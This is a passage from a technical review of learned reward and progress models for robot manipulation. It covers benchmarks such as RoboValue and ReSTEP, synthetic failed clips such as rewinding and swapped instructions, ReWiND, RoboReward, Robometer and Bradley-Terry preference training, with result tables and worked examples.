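RoboValue tests newer models on failures that its creators staged. An operator introduces one error, then ignores it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. In the tea-set task, for example, the robot drops the teapot's lid on the way to the pot, then leaves it where it fell, puts it on properly, or picks it up and drops it again. In every version, the robot goes on to place the canister and the tongs correctly, so the failures end with most of the task done. This makes them harder to recognise than an attempt that made no progress.

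#### Telling success from failure

For each attempt e, Liu and colleagues average the scores over the last 2% of the video to get a final score z(e). Success accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one success and one failure at the same task, in which the success has the higher final score:

SA = (number of pairs with z(success) > z(failure)) / (number of pairs).

The comparison uses final scores, so it avoids the length problem of sums. If no scores tie, SA for a task equals the area under the ROC curve, the measure the TOPReward study used.

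The table gives results for the standard setting, multiplied by 100. RoboFAC is a model trained to answer questions about failures in simulated robot videos. Robo-Dopamine also received one demonstration of each task.

| Scorer | Success accuracy (higher is better) | Failure-timing error (lower is better) | Recovery (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.34 | 32.18 | 16.83 |
| Constant | 0 | 72.40 | 0 |
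| Linear in time | 51.33 | 72.40 | 0 |
| RoboReward-8B | 31.31 | 31.90 | 2.60 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.81 | 36.99 | 15.98 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 72.63 | 35.66 | 33.80 |
| Robometer-4B | 81.29 | 29.76 | 24.83 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.12 | 41.29 | 23.18 |
| Flora | 89.95 | 25.46 | 26.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 | 29.72 | 32.53 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B preview | 86.36 | 28.40 | 38.75 |

The best models distinguish most successes from failures. TOPReward-32B barely does better than random numbers on this test. It had an area under the curve of 0.965 in its creators' test, but that test used different failures and did not rely on the score alone.

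An average can also hide poor results on individual tasks. In simulation, Robometer's success accuracy was 98.38% on folding clothes but only 49.54% on arranging number tiles, which is about the same as guessing.

#### Do ties explain RoboReward's low score?

RoboReward's 31.31 is well below the random scorer, which would normally suggest that it prefers failures. But SA counts a tie as a miss, and RoboReward can only give five different grades. If a success and a near miss both get the top grade, the pair counts against it. The constant scorer shows the extreme case, with nothing but ties and an SA of 0. (The linear scorer gets 51.33 even though it ends every attempt at almost the same value, probably because small differences in sampling decide each pair.)

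The usual remedy is to count a tie as half a correct answer, which gives the constant scorer 50. The published tables don't give RoboReward's share of ties on this measure, but the possible range is easy to work out. If none of its misses were ties, the corrected score would stay at 31.31. If all of them were, it would be

31.31 + (100 − 31.31)/2 ≈ 65.7.

For the 4B version, which scored 28.10, the upper limit is about 64.

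Many of the misses are probably ties. The 8B model scored exactly 0 on four simulated tasks, as it would if it gave identical grades. When Liu and colleagues changed one detail of an instruction, the same model gave tied results in 28% to 50% of cases, depending on the kind of change. Ties could therefore explain why it fell below chance, but not the whole gap to Robometer, which scored 81.29, since even the most generous correction leaves RoboReward about 16 points behind. A tie is still a real limitation for a user choosing between near misses and successes, because it gives no basis for the choice.

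#### Finding when the failure began

The timing test takes the largest fall in the score as the model's estimate of when things went wrong. It uses attempts with one error, either left alone or successfully corrected:

1. Sample the score five times a second.
2. Ignore small reversals, meaning those less than 0.2 times the largest drop in the video.
3. Find the largest remaining fall, and take the peak just before it as the estimated start of the failure, t̂.
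4. Compare this with the start t* that a person marked. The error is |t̂ − t*|/T, where T is the time of the last frame. If the score never falls, the error is the largest possible one, max(t*, T − t*)/T.

In rollout C, the state-based score peaks at frame 60, just as the cup drops, so its error is 0. The time-only and motion-only scores never fall, so each has an error of 60/100 = 0.6.

Flora had the lowest error, at 25.46, which on a 40-second video means missing the start of the failure by about ten seconds on average. Random numbers give an average miss of about thirteen seconds. RynnValue-4B had a higher error than random numbers, even though it separated successes from failures well at the end of the video.

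A model whose score falls near a failure can still do badly on this test if the score falls further at another moment. In one video, RoboFAC's score fell near the actual failure but had fallen more during normal work earlier, which gave an error of 45%. Robo-Dopamine's error on the same video was 2.5%.

#### Following a recovery

The recovery test checks the direction of the score in each stage of an attempt. For the samples v(i) in a stage, each weighted by the time w(i) it represents, the direction is

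D = Σ w(i)w(j)[v(j) − v(i)] / Σ w(i)w(j)|v(j) − v(i)|,

where both sums run over all pairs with i before j. D is 1 if the score never falls, −1 if it never rises, and 0 by definition if it does not change at all.

The score must fall during the initial error in all three versions. After that:

- If the robot ignores the error, the score must not rise overall.
- If the robot corrects the error, the score must rise during the attempt and go on rising once the correction has visibly worked.
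- If the correction fails, the score must rise during the attempt and fall once the failure is visible.

An attempt earns 1 if every stage has the right direction and 0 otherwise. If each direction were a coin toss, the three versions would pass with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The average is 1/6, or 16.67 out of 100, close to the random scorer's 16.83.

The 8B preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 had the best result, 38.75, which is better than chance but far from reliable. It passed 50.3% of successful recoveries, 38.4% of failed ones and 27.5% of ignored errors. Once the outcome was visible, its score rose in 85.1% of successful recoveries but fell in only 48.5% of failed ones. The gap was wider for TOPReward-32B, at 79.4% and 28.3%. Both models tend to raise their score after a correction whether or not it worked, as a scorer that tracked only motion might.

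RoboReward's 2.60 is again partly due to ties. Its grade fell during the initial error in only about a tenth of attempts, and a grade that stays level fails that stage.

The test debatably requires the score to rise when the robot reaches for the dropped cup but never gets hold of it. A strict state-based score would stay at 0 during this attempt because nothing about the cup has improved, and the test would mark it wrong. Some of the low test scores may reflect this, so the results for each stage are more informative than the total.

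Published examples can look much better than these averages. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows videos in which Robo-Dopamine's score drops sharply when a block falls and then follows the robot's recovery. These examples show that the model can respond correctly when a block visibly falls, but not how often it does. Liang and colleagues found that the smaller 3B version detected fewer than half of the decreases in task state.

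### Tracking progress through errors and recovery

RoboValue is used to check the direction of the score. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also gives each frame a target value. Its dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings (about 15.7 hours) of a robot doing two logistics jobs: turning parcels so that the label shows, and scanning medicine bottles and putting them in a basket. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

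Of these recordings, 263 contain a mistake, and all but 18 of them show the bottle task. Many come from sessions in which a policy ran on its own and a person stepped in when needed. Every recording ends in success, so ReSTEP tests whether a score tracks a setback and recovery, but not whether it detects a failed attempt.

#### How the labels fall

Within a stage, the target rises in a straight line from the stage's starting value to its final value. During an error of L frames it falls instead, by

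β = min(α, v/L)

per frame, where α is the rate at which it had been rising and v is its value when the error began. The v/L term keeps it from going below zero. After the error, the target rises again, just fast enough to reach the stage's final value on time.

Suppose the target for the cup task has risen by 0.01 per frame to 0.4 when the robot drops the cup. If the annotator marks five frames as an error, the target falls to 0.35. If the annotator marks twenty, it falls to 0.2, even though the cup is on the table in both cases. The annotator decides when the target falls, but how far it falls still depends on elapsed time. Wang and colleagues describe the targets as a proxy and released the underlying marks so that others can build different targets.

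#### A model with a running memory

REMORA, the model that comes with the dataset, reads the video one frame at a time. For each camera it keeps eight memory slots, which are lists of numbers that summarise what it has seen. With every new frame it computes a candidate memory C and a set of weights G between 0 and 1, then mixes old and new:

M(t) = normalise[(1 − G)·M(t − 1) + G·C].

Where a weight is near 0, the memory keeps its old content, so it can preserve evidence of an earlier step after that evidence has left the camera's view.

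REMORA then predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values between 0 and 1. If the picture could belong to either of two stages, the distribution may have two peaks, for example at 0.3 and 0.7. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, so after an estimate of 0.68 it would choose 0.7. Averaging the peaks would give 0.5, which matches neither stage.

The table compares REMORA with a version of it that uses the median of the distribution, and with SARM, an earlier model that predicts the stage of a task and the progress within it. All three learned from the same targets. Error is the average distance from the target on a 0-to-1 scale, and correlation is the rank correlation with the target.

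| Model | Parcels: error | Parcels: correlation | Bottles: error | Bottles: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.0110 | 0.999 | 0.0331 | 0.959 |
| REMORA with median | 0.0109 | 0.999 | 0.0604 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 0.0177 | 0.988 | 0.0347 | 0.978 |

The parcel results provide almost no evidence about mistakes, because only one of the 196 test recordings contains one. In the bottle test, 25 of the 120 recordings do. On that test, choosing a peak instead of the median nearly halved the error, but REMORA was only slightly more accurate than SARM and ordered the frames less well. REMORA's curves were much smoother than SARM's on both tasks.

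Even in the bottle data, error frames make up only about 3% of the labelled frames, so a model could score all of them wrongly and still have a low average error. Wang and colleagues plot one recording in which REMORA follows a setback more closely than SARM, but the averages in the table mix error frames with all the others. Preferring the peak nearest to the last estimate might also delay the response to a sudden drop, because the estimate stays near the old value for as long as the model's output has a peak there. Measuring the prediction error separately inside the marked intervals would show whether this delay occurs.

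### A procedure for failed attempts

1. For each task, record successes and every kind of failure in the opening table, with the same cameras and similar starting positions. Staging one error with several continuations, as in RoboValue, gives close comparisons. Add failures from real policies, since an operator acting out a mistake may not move as a policy does. Have a person mark when each error begins, when any recovery attempt begins and when its outcome becomes visible.

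2. Compare final scores within each task. Average the last few frames, count the share of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher, give half credit for ties and report the share of ties separately. Avoid sums over the whole rollout, unless they add up progress differences, which leave only the last score minus the first. If the robot will act on a fixed threshold, test that threshold too. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, counts an attempt as a predicted success if its final score reaches 0.9, and includes successes with retries in the test.

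3. Check the score around each error. *Grana* (2026) has a simple measure for errors that the robot goes on to correct. It takes the last score before the error, the lowest score in the next three seconds and the score after the recovery, and counts the response as correct if the middle value is the lowest. It has no minimum size for the fall, so noise can pass. With one score per second, about three scores lie in the window, and for random numbers the lowest of the five values is one of those three 60% of the time. Require a fall larger than the score's usual fluctuations on clean successes. For errors that the robot never corrects, check that the score stays down until the robot makes real progress on another step.

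4. Run the baselines from the reversal test on these recordings too. If the time-only scorer beats chance, the successes and failures differ in length or in how they were sampled, and the recordings need fixing before the results mean much.

5. Report each kind of failure separately, with the number of attempts. A model that handles stalls but gives full marks for a drop followed by the usual motion is probably following the arm. One that handles both but scores the bowl as highly as the cup is not using the instruction. If it fails only on near misses, look at the camera views before blaming the model, because the decisive centimetre may not be visible in them.

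## Adding reversed, cut and failed attempts to the training data

On clean demonstrations, a model can predict every label by tracking elapsed time or the arm's movement instead of the cup. The obvious fix is to add training clips in which time passes without progress. Failed attempts provide such clips but are scarce, so researchers also make synthetic negatives, artificial bad examples usually made by editing a successful video or its instruction.

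### What each edit changes

The table shows four ways to turn a successful recording of the cup task into a bad example.

| Edit | In the cup task | Shortcut it removes | Shortcut it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind | The arm carries the cup towards the shelf, then back | Counting frames | The arm's position |
| Cut before completion | The clip ends with the cup in the air | Treating the end of a clip as success | The arm's position and the clip's length |
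| Swap the instruction | A clean success gets the instruction "put the bowl on the shelf" | Ignoring the instruction | Time or arm position, whenever the instruction fits the video |
| Perturb the actions | The gripper closes beside the cup and carries nothing to the shelf | The arm's usual routine | Shaky movement |

Rewinding makes the labels fall while the clip gets longer, so the frame count no longer predicts them. The arm's position still predicts them, as it does in the reversal test.

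A cut clip stops before the task is finished, and its last frame gets a low label. A model that has learned to score every last frame as a success will get this wrong. But a model could still get it right without judging success, because the arm has also stopped early and the clip is shorter than a complete one. The cut also has to come before the task is complete, and operators often keep recording after that point. *Robometer* checked ten recordings from each data source and estimated the point by which nine out of ten tasks were complete. For one dataset this was 70% of the way through the recording, so a cut at 80% would usually show a success.

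Swapping the instruction gives the same frames two different labels, so a score based only on the video can't match both. A model could still check whether the instruction fits the objects and actions in the video, then count frames if it does.

Perturbing actions means replaying the recorded movements with small random errors. Of the four edits, only this one can show the usual routine with the wrong result. *Robometer* created failures by adding random noise to every action in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The replay needs a simulator or a real robot, because the objects have to respond to the changed movements. Someone must also check the outcome, since a slightly disturbed attempt can still succeed. These successful attempts are worth keeping, because if shaky movements appear only in failures, the model can learn to penalise shaking.

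### ReWiND

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used rewinding to train a reward model that could teach a robot new tasks from written instructions, without new demonstrations. The model scores each frame using the instruction and the frames so far. Two pre-trained encoders, one for images and one for text, turn the frames and instruction into embeddings and stay fixed during training. A small transformer, a network that combines a sequence of inputs through attention, then produces the scores. It receives 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip.

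Transformers usually receive a code for the position of each input. Zhang and colleagues add one only to the first frame, because codes on every frame would let the model read the elapsed time directly. The model can still count frames, but less easily. If it averages the first t frames, the marked frame contributes 1/t of the average, which reveals t.

The training data include about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace. Roughly 350,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment supply 80% of each training batch. A language model writes extra versions of the instructions for the workspace tasks.

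#### One rewound clip

To rewind a demonstration of T frames, the training program picks a random turning point i and a random number of frames k. The new clip shows frames 1 to i, then frames i − 1 back to i − k. Every frame keeps its original time label, so the loss is

Σ [R(t) − t/T]² for t = 1 to i, plus Σ [R(i + s) − (i − s)/T]² for s = 1 to k,

where R(n) is the model's score at frame n of the new clip.

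Suppose a cup demonstration has 100 frames, and the program plays 60 forwards and then 20 backwards. The table compares the labels with a score equal to the number of frames played divided by 100.

| Frame of new clip | Original frame | Label | Frame count / 100 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 60 (turning point) | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 61 | 59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.0004 |
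| 70 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 80 (end) | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The counting score has no error on the original demonstration, but its squared errors on this clip add up to about 1.15.

The program rewinds each video with 80% probability. In a tenth of the rewound videos, it reverses only the last three frames, to imitate attempts that come close to success. Independently, with 20% probability, it pairs a video with the wrong instruction and sets the target to 0 for every frame. Zhang and colleagues chose these rates in small early experiments and did not tune them extensively.

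#### Results on failed rollouts

The researchers tested ReWiND on 17 simulated tasks from Meta-World that it had not seen in training. For each task, they trained a policy from scratch and saved two failures, two near-successes and two successes from different points in the policy's training. They checked whether ReWiND's average scores put the three groups in the right order. The rank correlation was 0.82 for ReWiND and 0.47 for the best alternative, a version of LIV trained further on the same demonstrations.

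They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The first two columns of results show how well the scores order the frames of successful videos, as VOC does. The last column gives the correlation for the three groups of rollouts.

| Version | Training videos | Videos of new tasks | Rollout groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
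| Position code on every frame | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Without extra instructions | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Without Open X-Embodiment | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Without workspace demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Rewinding raised the correlation on rollouts from 0.56 to 0.82. This difference doesn't show up on the training videos, which both versions order perfectly. With three groups per task and no ties, a correlation of 0.82 over 17 tasks means that at most six tasks were out of order. Without rewinding, between four and 15 tasks could have been out of order. The test is small, with two rollouts in each group.

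Adding position codes to every frame improved the ordering of successful videos but made the ranking of rollouts worse. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned to raise its score regardless of the images. This version was still trained with rewinding, so rewinding did not fully cancel the effect of the position codes.

The last row shows how much the model depends on demonstrations from the robot's own workspace. *Robometer* reports a similar weakness in a larger version of ReWiND trained on more than a million recordings. That version's ranking of attempts from outside the training data had a Kendall's τ of 0.01, no better than chance.

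#### Results in policy learning

Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy on the demonstrations and then let it practise new tasks, using ReWiND's score at each step as the reward. On eight new Meta-World tasks, the policies reached an interquartile mean success rate of 79% (the average without the highest and lowest quarters of the results) after 100,000 steps, about twice that of the best alternative. Policies rewarded only for success had success rates near zero.

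The method also worked on a pair of low-cost robot arms, where an hour of practice per task raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. The tasks included folding a towel, opening a bin among clutter and putting a "fruit-colored object" in a box. With rewards from Video-Language Critic, a model trained to give later frames higher scores, the policy improved only from 8% to 10%.

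These policies also received a bonus when they succeeded. In simulation the bonus was 200 points, while the learned score could add at most 128 per attempt. On the real robot, a person decided when the task was complete. The experiments therefore show that ReWiND can guide a policy towards the goal when something else confirms success. The researchers did not train a policy with the version that lacked rewinding, so we can't tell from these experiments how much rewinding contributed.

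### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, criticise rewinding for disregarding the content of the demonstration. Their edits use that content: a language model reads a description of the video and writes instructions that the robot only partly carried out. RoboReward gives the whole attempt one grade, based on the final scene:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
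- 2: there is a small change towards the goal.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
- 4: only one minor requirement is unmet.
- 5: every requirement is met.

Rollout C, in which the robot drops the cup and then makes the usual motion, would get a 1 if the cup ended up back where it started. Rollout D might get a 4, since releasing the gripper can count as a minor requirement under the grading rules.

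Before choosing this scale, Lee and colleagues compared kinds of reward on three simulated tasks. Policies learned almost as well from a learned five-level score as from the simulator's true success signal. A learned yes-or-no score was clearly worse, and a continuous progress score had no real advantage over five levels.

#### Writing instructions that the robot failed to follow

The data come from successful demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment, which start with a grade of 5, and from RoboArena, where the evaluators' scores supply the grades. To make negatives from a successful demonstration, the researchers use two language models in four steps:

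1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans alternative tasks for which the same video would earn grades 1, 2, 3 and 4.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3, writes one instruction for each grade.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and grades against the video and rejects sets that are inconsistent.

For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the instruction "clean the pot" would get a score of 1. "Place the pepper on the shelf" would get partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. To grade such partial matches, a model has to check where the object ended up as well as whether it is the one named in the instruction.

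The researchers also cut successful videos at early, middle and late points and keep the original instruction. GPT-5 mini checks these grades too, which should catch many clips that end after the task is complete. A cut just before the gripper opens ends with the same scene as rollout D. The full collection has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 are for training.

#### The benchmark

The test set contains 2,831 examples and shares no task descriptions with the training set. One person checked each example and discarded it if the grade was wrong. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

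RoboReward-8B had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665, compared with 0.892 for the same network before this training. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, ahead of the larger GPT-5 at 0.811. GPT-5 mini's ranking may be partly due to its role in creating the test. It planned and checked the edited examples, and the human reviewers saw its reasoning when making their decisions.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the edits by training the 4B model without them.

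| Training data | Error on all subsets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without cut clips | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without cut clips or new instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The edits greatly reduced the overall error but made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures come from real policies. The researchers conclude that RoboArena's failures, all from one type of robot, don't prepare a model for the variety of robots and scenes elsewhere. That is plausible, but the negatives in the other subsets come from the same editing process as the training data. The improvement there could mean that the model has learned to judge failures on other robots or only to grade edited examples, and testing it on real failures from those robots would show which.

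#### Training a real robot

The policy experiment gives more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues used the grade given at the end of each attempt to improve a policy on two tasks that RoboReward was not trained on. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
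| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward came much closer to human feedback than Google's robotics model did. The Google model's errors included giving full marks when a drawer stayed closed and a 2 when the robot had opened it. However, the test covered only two tasks on one robot, and the researchers did not train a policy with a version of RoboReward that lacked the edited examples.

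### The cup that falls while the arm carries on

Tian and colleagues object that altered successes can't faithfully represent the failures of a policy that reacts to the results of its own actions. Rollout C is a good test of this objection, because a rewound demonstration shows the cup travelling back in the gripper instead of falling. Rewinding can imitate a failed grasp if the video reverses just after the fingers close, because the gripper then opens and backs away from a cup that is still on the table. But wherever the video reverses, it never shows an open gripper at the shelf with the cup on the table.

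The limitation applies to any cue that is visible in a single frame. A rewound clip reorders the original frames but keeps their labels. If a scorer can predict every label in the original demonstration from the arm's position, it can also predict every label in the rewound versions, so its loss on them is zero, however many there are. At the end of rollout C, the same scorer outputs 1 where the correct score is 0. Training on a single, correctly labelled recording of C therefore pushes the model to use information about the cup, which rewound clips cannot do.

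Rewinding still helps with real failures. The ReWiND test used rollouts from policies acting on their own, and leaving out rewinding made the ranking much worse. In one example, a policy gets stuck near a button, and ReWiND's score reflects the partial progress. Rewinding should help with this kind of failure, because time passes during a stall without progress. Zhang and colleagues don't report results by type of failure, so the improvement may come mostly from stalls and retreats.

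A model can also learn more than its training examples require. In one of two selected failures, TimeRewarder gave no credit when a robot made the window-opening motion in mid-air. But ReWiND's agreement with human rankings fell towards chance on the hardest RoboArena tasks. *Robometer* shows RoboReward giving high scores to an attempt after the robot drops a marker, and reports that it often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object. The second error is surprising because RoboReward was trained so heavily on changed instructions. *Robometer* presents a competing model, though, and its researchers chose the marker example.

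Like the reversal test, rewinding can produce physically impossible clips. Zhang and colleagues argue that these clips should not harm training because a robot will never encounter them. But a model that learns from them to penalise unnatural motion would be unprepared for a falling cup, because the cup's motion is natural.

#### What real failures cost

Editing a video avoids the robot time, risk of damage and human work that a real attempt involves. For each real attempt, someone has to reset the scene, return the objects to similar positions and make sure the next policy is safe to run.

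Tian and colleagues note that laboratories already produce many failures while debugging and deploying robots, and ask them to stop discarding the recordings. They also recommend generating failures with simulators and video models, but as a supplement to real data, since simulators handle complex physics and rare events poorly. Real failures can be used to correct a simulator, which then generates more varied examples.

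Some useful failures are also easy to stage. An operator could imitate rollout C by moving the cup a few centimetres to one side, checking that the path is clear and replaying a recorded demonstration. The arm would repeat the recorded movements with an empty gripper, and nothing would fall.

### Training with no failures, a few or many

When the training data contains no failed attempts, rewinding is the best starting point for a model that scores every frame, because it needs no labels and directly discourages the model from counting frames. The training data should also pair clips with wrong instructions, including nearly correct ones if a language model can check them, and should leave out position codes and timestamps. A model that grades whole attempts should train on cut clips with checked grades. If a simulator is available, perturbed replays are worth adding, because with the other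 edits alone the model can still rely on the arm's position. Until the model has passed a test on real failures, a person or a separate sensor should decide whether the robot has succeeded.

A team with only a few dozen real failures should set some aside for testing before using any for training. The training examples should be ones in which the robot completes the usual motion but gets the wrong result, because edited videos cover these least well. Training should still include the edited clips, with the real failures sampled more often than their share of the data. If the model accepts examples in its prompt, including a failure with a score for every frame can help without retraining, as it did when Tian and colleagues tested GVL.

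A team with many recorded failures can train on them directly and check which robots, tasks and types of error they cover. RoboReward's training set had more than 7,000 examples from RoboArena, and adding edited examples brought no measurable improvement on new attempts from that source. Edited examples may still help with robots or instructions that the failures don't cover. The main difficulty becomes labelling, because few failed attempts come with a score for every frame, and labels based on elapsed time would be wrong for them. Grading the final scene avoids this problem, as does recording only which of two attempts went better.

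## Learning from rankings of frames and attempts

Someone who watches a robot drop a cup may not know whether the attempt deserves 0.1 or 0.3 for progress, but can easily tell that it went worse than an attempt that put the cup on the shelf. A preference pair records this kind of judgement as two frames, clips or rollouts and a label for the better one. A model can learn from such pairs without a target value for either item.

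### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two items have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that A is better is

P(A better than B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log P for the item labelled better. Suppose a model gives rollout A (the clean success) a score of 2 and rollout C (the drop followed by the usual motion) a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability that A is better is 82% and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 18% and the loss 1.70.

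The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two rollouts' scores, so scores of 12 and 10.5 give the same result as any other pair in which the first is 1.5 higher. A rollout's score is commonly the sum of its per-frame scores, so training on whole rollouts also produces a reward for each frame.

### Order in time and order of outcomes

A single successful video provides thousands of pairs without human labeling, because a program can pick any two frames and label the later one as better. But this label depends only on frame order, so it adds no information to the time labels. A scorer that counts frames gets every pair right. If its score for frame t of T is k·t/T, the predicted probability that frame 60 of 100 is better than frame 40 is 1/(1 + e^−0.2k), which is 0.55 for k = 1 and 0.98 for k = 20. Increasing k can therefore bring the loss toward zero without any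 use of the images.

Ranking removes one of the two errors that Zhao and colleagues found in time labels. A ranking loss compares each frame only with others from its own video, so identical scenes in a fast and a slow recording no longer get conflicting labels. The other error remains, because a frame from just after an object is dropped still ranks above one from just before.

When whole attempts are ranked by outcome instead, the time-only and motion-only scorers give rollouts A and C equal scores, because both last 100 frames and contain the same arm routine. The probability assigned to the correct ranking is then 0.5, however large the scores are. This gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, which only a scorer that uses the cup can improve on.

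The table shows how the three idealised scorers order several pairs of clips by final score. Both clips in a pair have the same number of frames.

| Pair | Better item | Time-only | Motion-only | State-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames 20 and 60 of rollout A | Frame 60 | Right | Right | Right |
| A played forwards, and A partly rewound | Forwards | Tie | Right | Right |
| Robot shelves the cup, and robot shelves a bowl | Cup | Tie | Tie | Right |
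| A, and D (never releases) | A | Tie | Right | Right |
| A, and C (drop, then the usual motion) | A | Tie | Tie | Right |

A comparison of whole attempts still doesn't show when an attempt went wrong. In rollout C, the robot worked correctly until frame 60, but the label counts against the entire attempt.

### Ranking frames of expert videos

*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) learns from the order of frames in expert videos, then adds a classifier. *Robometer* cites it as an example of training with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward for a scene s is

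r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))].

Here p(s) is the ranking component, D(s) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the scene comes from an expert video rather than the current policy's attempts, and α is a weight. Engineers can train the ranking component in advance on expert videos alone, but the classifier has to keep learning as the policy produces new attempts.

The formula probably includes D because ranking alone is not enough. Expert videos contain only scenes from successful work, so the ranking loss doesn't constrain the score of any other scene. If an open gripper beside the shelf usually comes late, the ranking component may score it highly with or without a cup, and a policy in training will find such scenes. If one of them has p = 0.9 but looks unlike the expert videos, with D = 0.1, its reward at α = 1 is −0.11 − 2.20 = −2.30. An early expert scene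 with p = 0.3 and D = 0.5 gets −1.20, so the policy gets a higher reward by staying close to what the expert did.

The classifier therefore supplies information that frame order lacks. If the policy keeps performing rollout C, only the cup distinguishes its last frames from the expert's, so training pushes the classifier to use the cup. But the classifier's labels record where a scene came from, not whether the attempt worked. The policy's successes are also labelled as policy data, and a recovery that no expert needed will not resemble the expert data. In rollout B, the classifier could penalise the robot for picking the cup up again.

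The researchers tested this reward on simulated and real manipulation tasks and applied the method to Ego4D. There is little independent evidence on failures. In the TimeRewarder study, Rank2Reward scored a window-opening motion made in mid-air as progress, but this was one selected attempt.

Video-Language Critic combines both kinds of information. As *Event2Reward* describes it, the method ranks the frames of a video in order and also learns to match videos with their descriptions, using failed attempts as extra mismatches. Matching uses a contrastive loss, which raises the score of a correct pair above the scores of incorrect ones. As with swapped instructions, a model that only counts frames cannot satisfy this loss. But policies trained on this score barely improved in the ReWiND study's real-robot experiments, which did not test the two parts of the loss separately.

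### Ranking whole attempts

*Robometer* applies outcome rankings on a large scale. Its training set, RBM-1M, contains about 1.06 million videos with instructions, showing people and 21 types of robot. This count may include several camera views of the same attempt. About 140,000 of the videos come from collections that mix successes and failures, and simulators produced nearly three quarters of those 140,000.

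Comparisons also let the researchers use recordings that don't suit time labels. They used Galaxea, a collection of 108,118 recordings from a two-armed mobile robot, only for comparisons because operators stopped recording at widely varying points after the task was done, which makes the last frame a poor marker of completion.

#### Three outputs

Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model. In training it receives an instruction and two clips of eight frames each, and produces three outputs:

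- a progress score from 0 to 1 for each frame of the first clip;
- a probability of success for each frame of the first clip;
- a probability that the first clip carries out the instruction better than the second.

The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three outputs. For successful recordings, the progress targets are time labels, which stay at 1 once the task is complete. Most failed attempts have no progress target, so they affect the progress score only through the network that the three outputs share.

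To produce its preference output, the network takes both clips together and predicts which is better. Bradley-Terry training would instead score each clip separately and compare the scores. When the researchers tested both methods on attempts from new settings, direct comparison gave a Kendall's τ of 0.643 and Bradley-Terry gave 0.325. They suggest that the network compares videos more accurately when it processes them together.

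After training, a robot needs only one video. The policy learns from the progress score, and the preference output is optional.

#### Where the pairs come from

The training program makes pairs in three ways, without asking people for new comparisons:

1. **Different outcomes.** It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts to which a human evaluator gave different scores.
2. **Different tasks.** It pairs videos of two tasks and keeps one of the instructions. The matching video is better, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so that the model can't rely on the look of a particular laboratory.
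3. **Rewinding.** It pairs a stretch of a successful video with a version that runs backwards for part or all of its length. The forward version is better, and the progress targets fall during the reversal.

#### Training without preferences

The researchers trained versions of the model without preferences or without failed attempts. They tested these versions on recordings from three universities that were not in the training data. The recordings included failed, partly successful and successful attempts at each task.

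| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The last column is the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures. If no scores tie, a τ of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%. VOC, which uses only successful videos, hardly changes, so a test on demonstrations would not have shown the improvement.

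Most of the gain in τ came before the model had seen a failed attempt, from pairs made by rewinding and by mixing tasks. Leaving out rewinding also hurt the full method most, lowering τ from 0.643 to 0.480, compared with 0.560 without pairs from different tasks and 0.585 without pairs with different outcomes. This is surprising, because rewound clips cannot reveal that a scorer tracks only motion. Rewinding probably helps more because rewound clips come with falling targets for every frame, which train the progress score directly, while failed attempts affect that score only through the shared network. The test recordings may also contain more stalls and retreats than attempts like rollout C.

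#### Failed attempts

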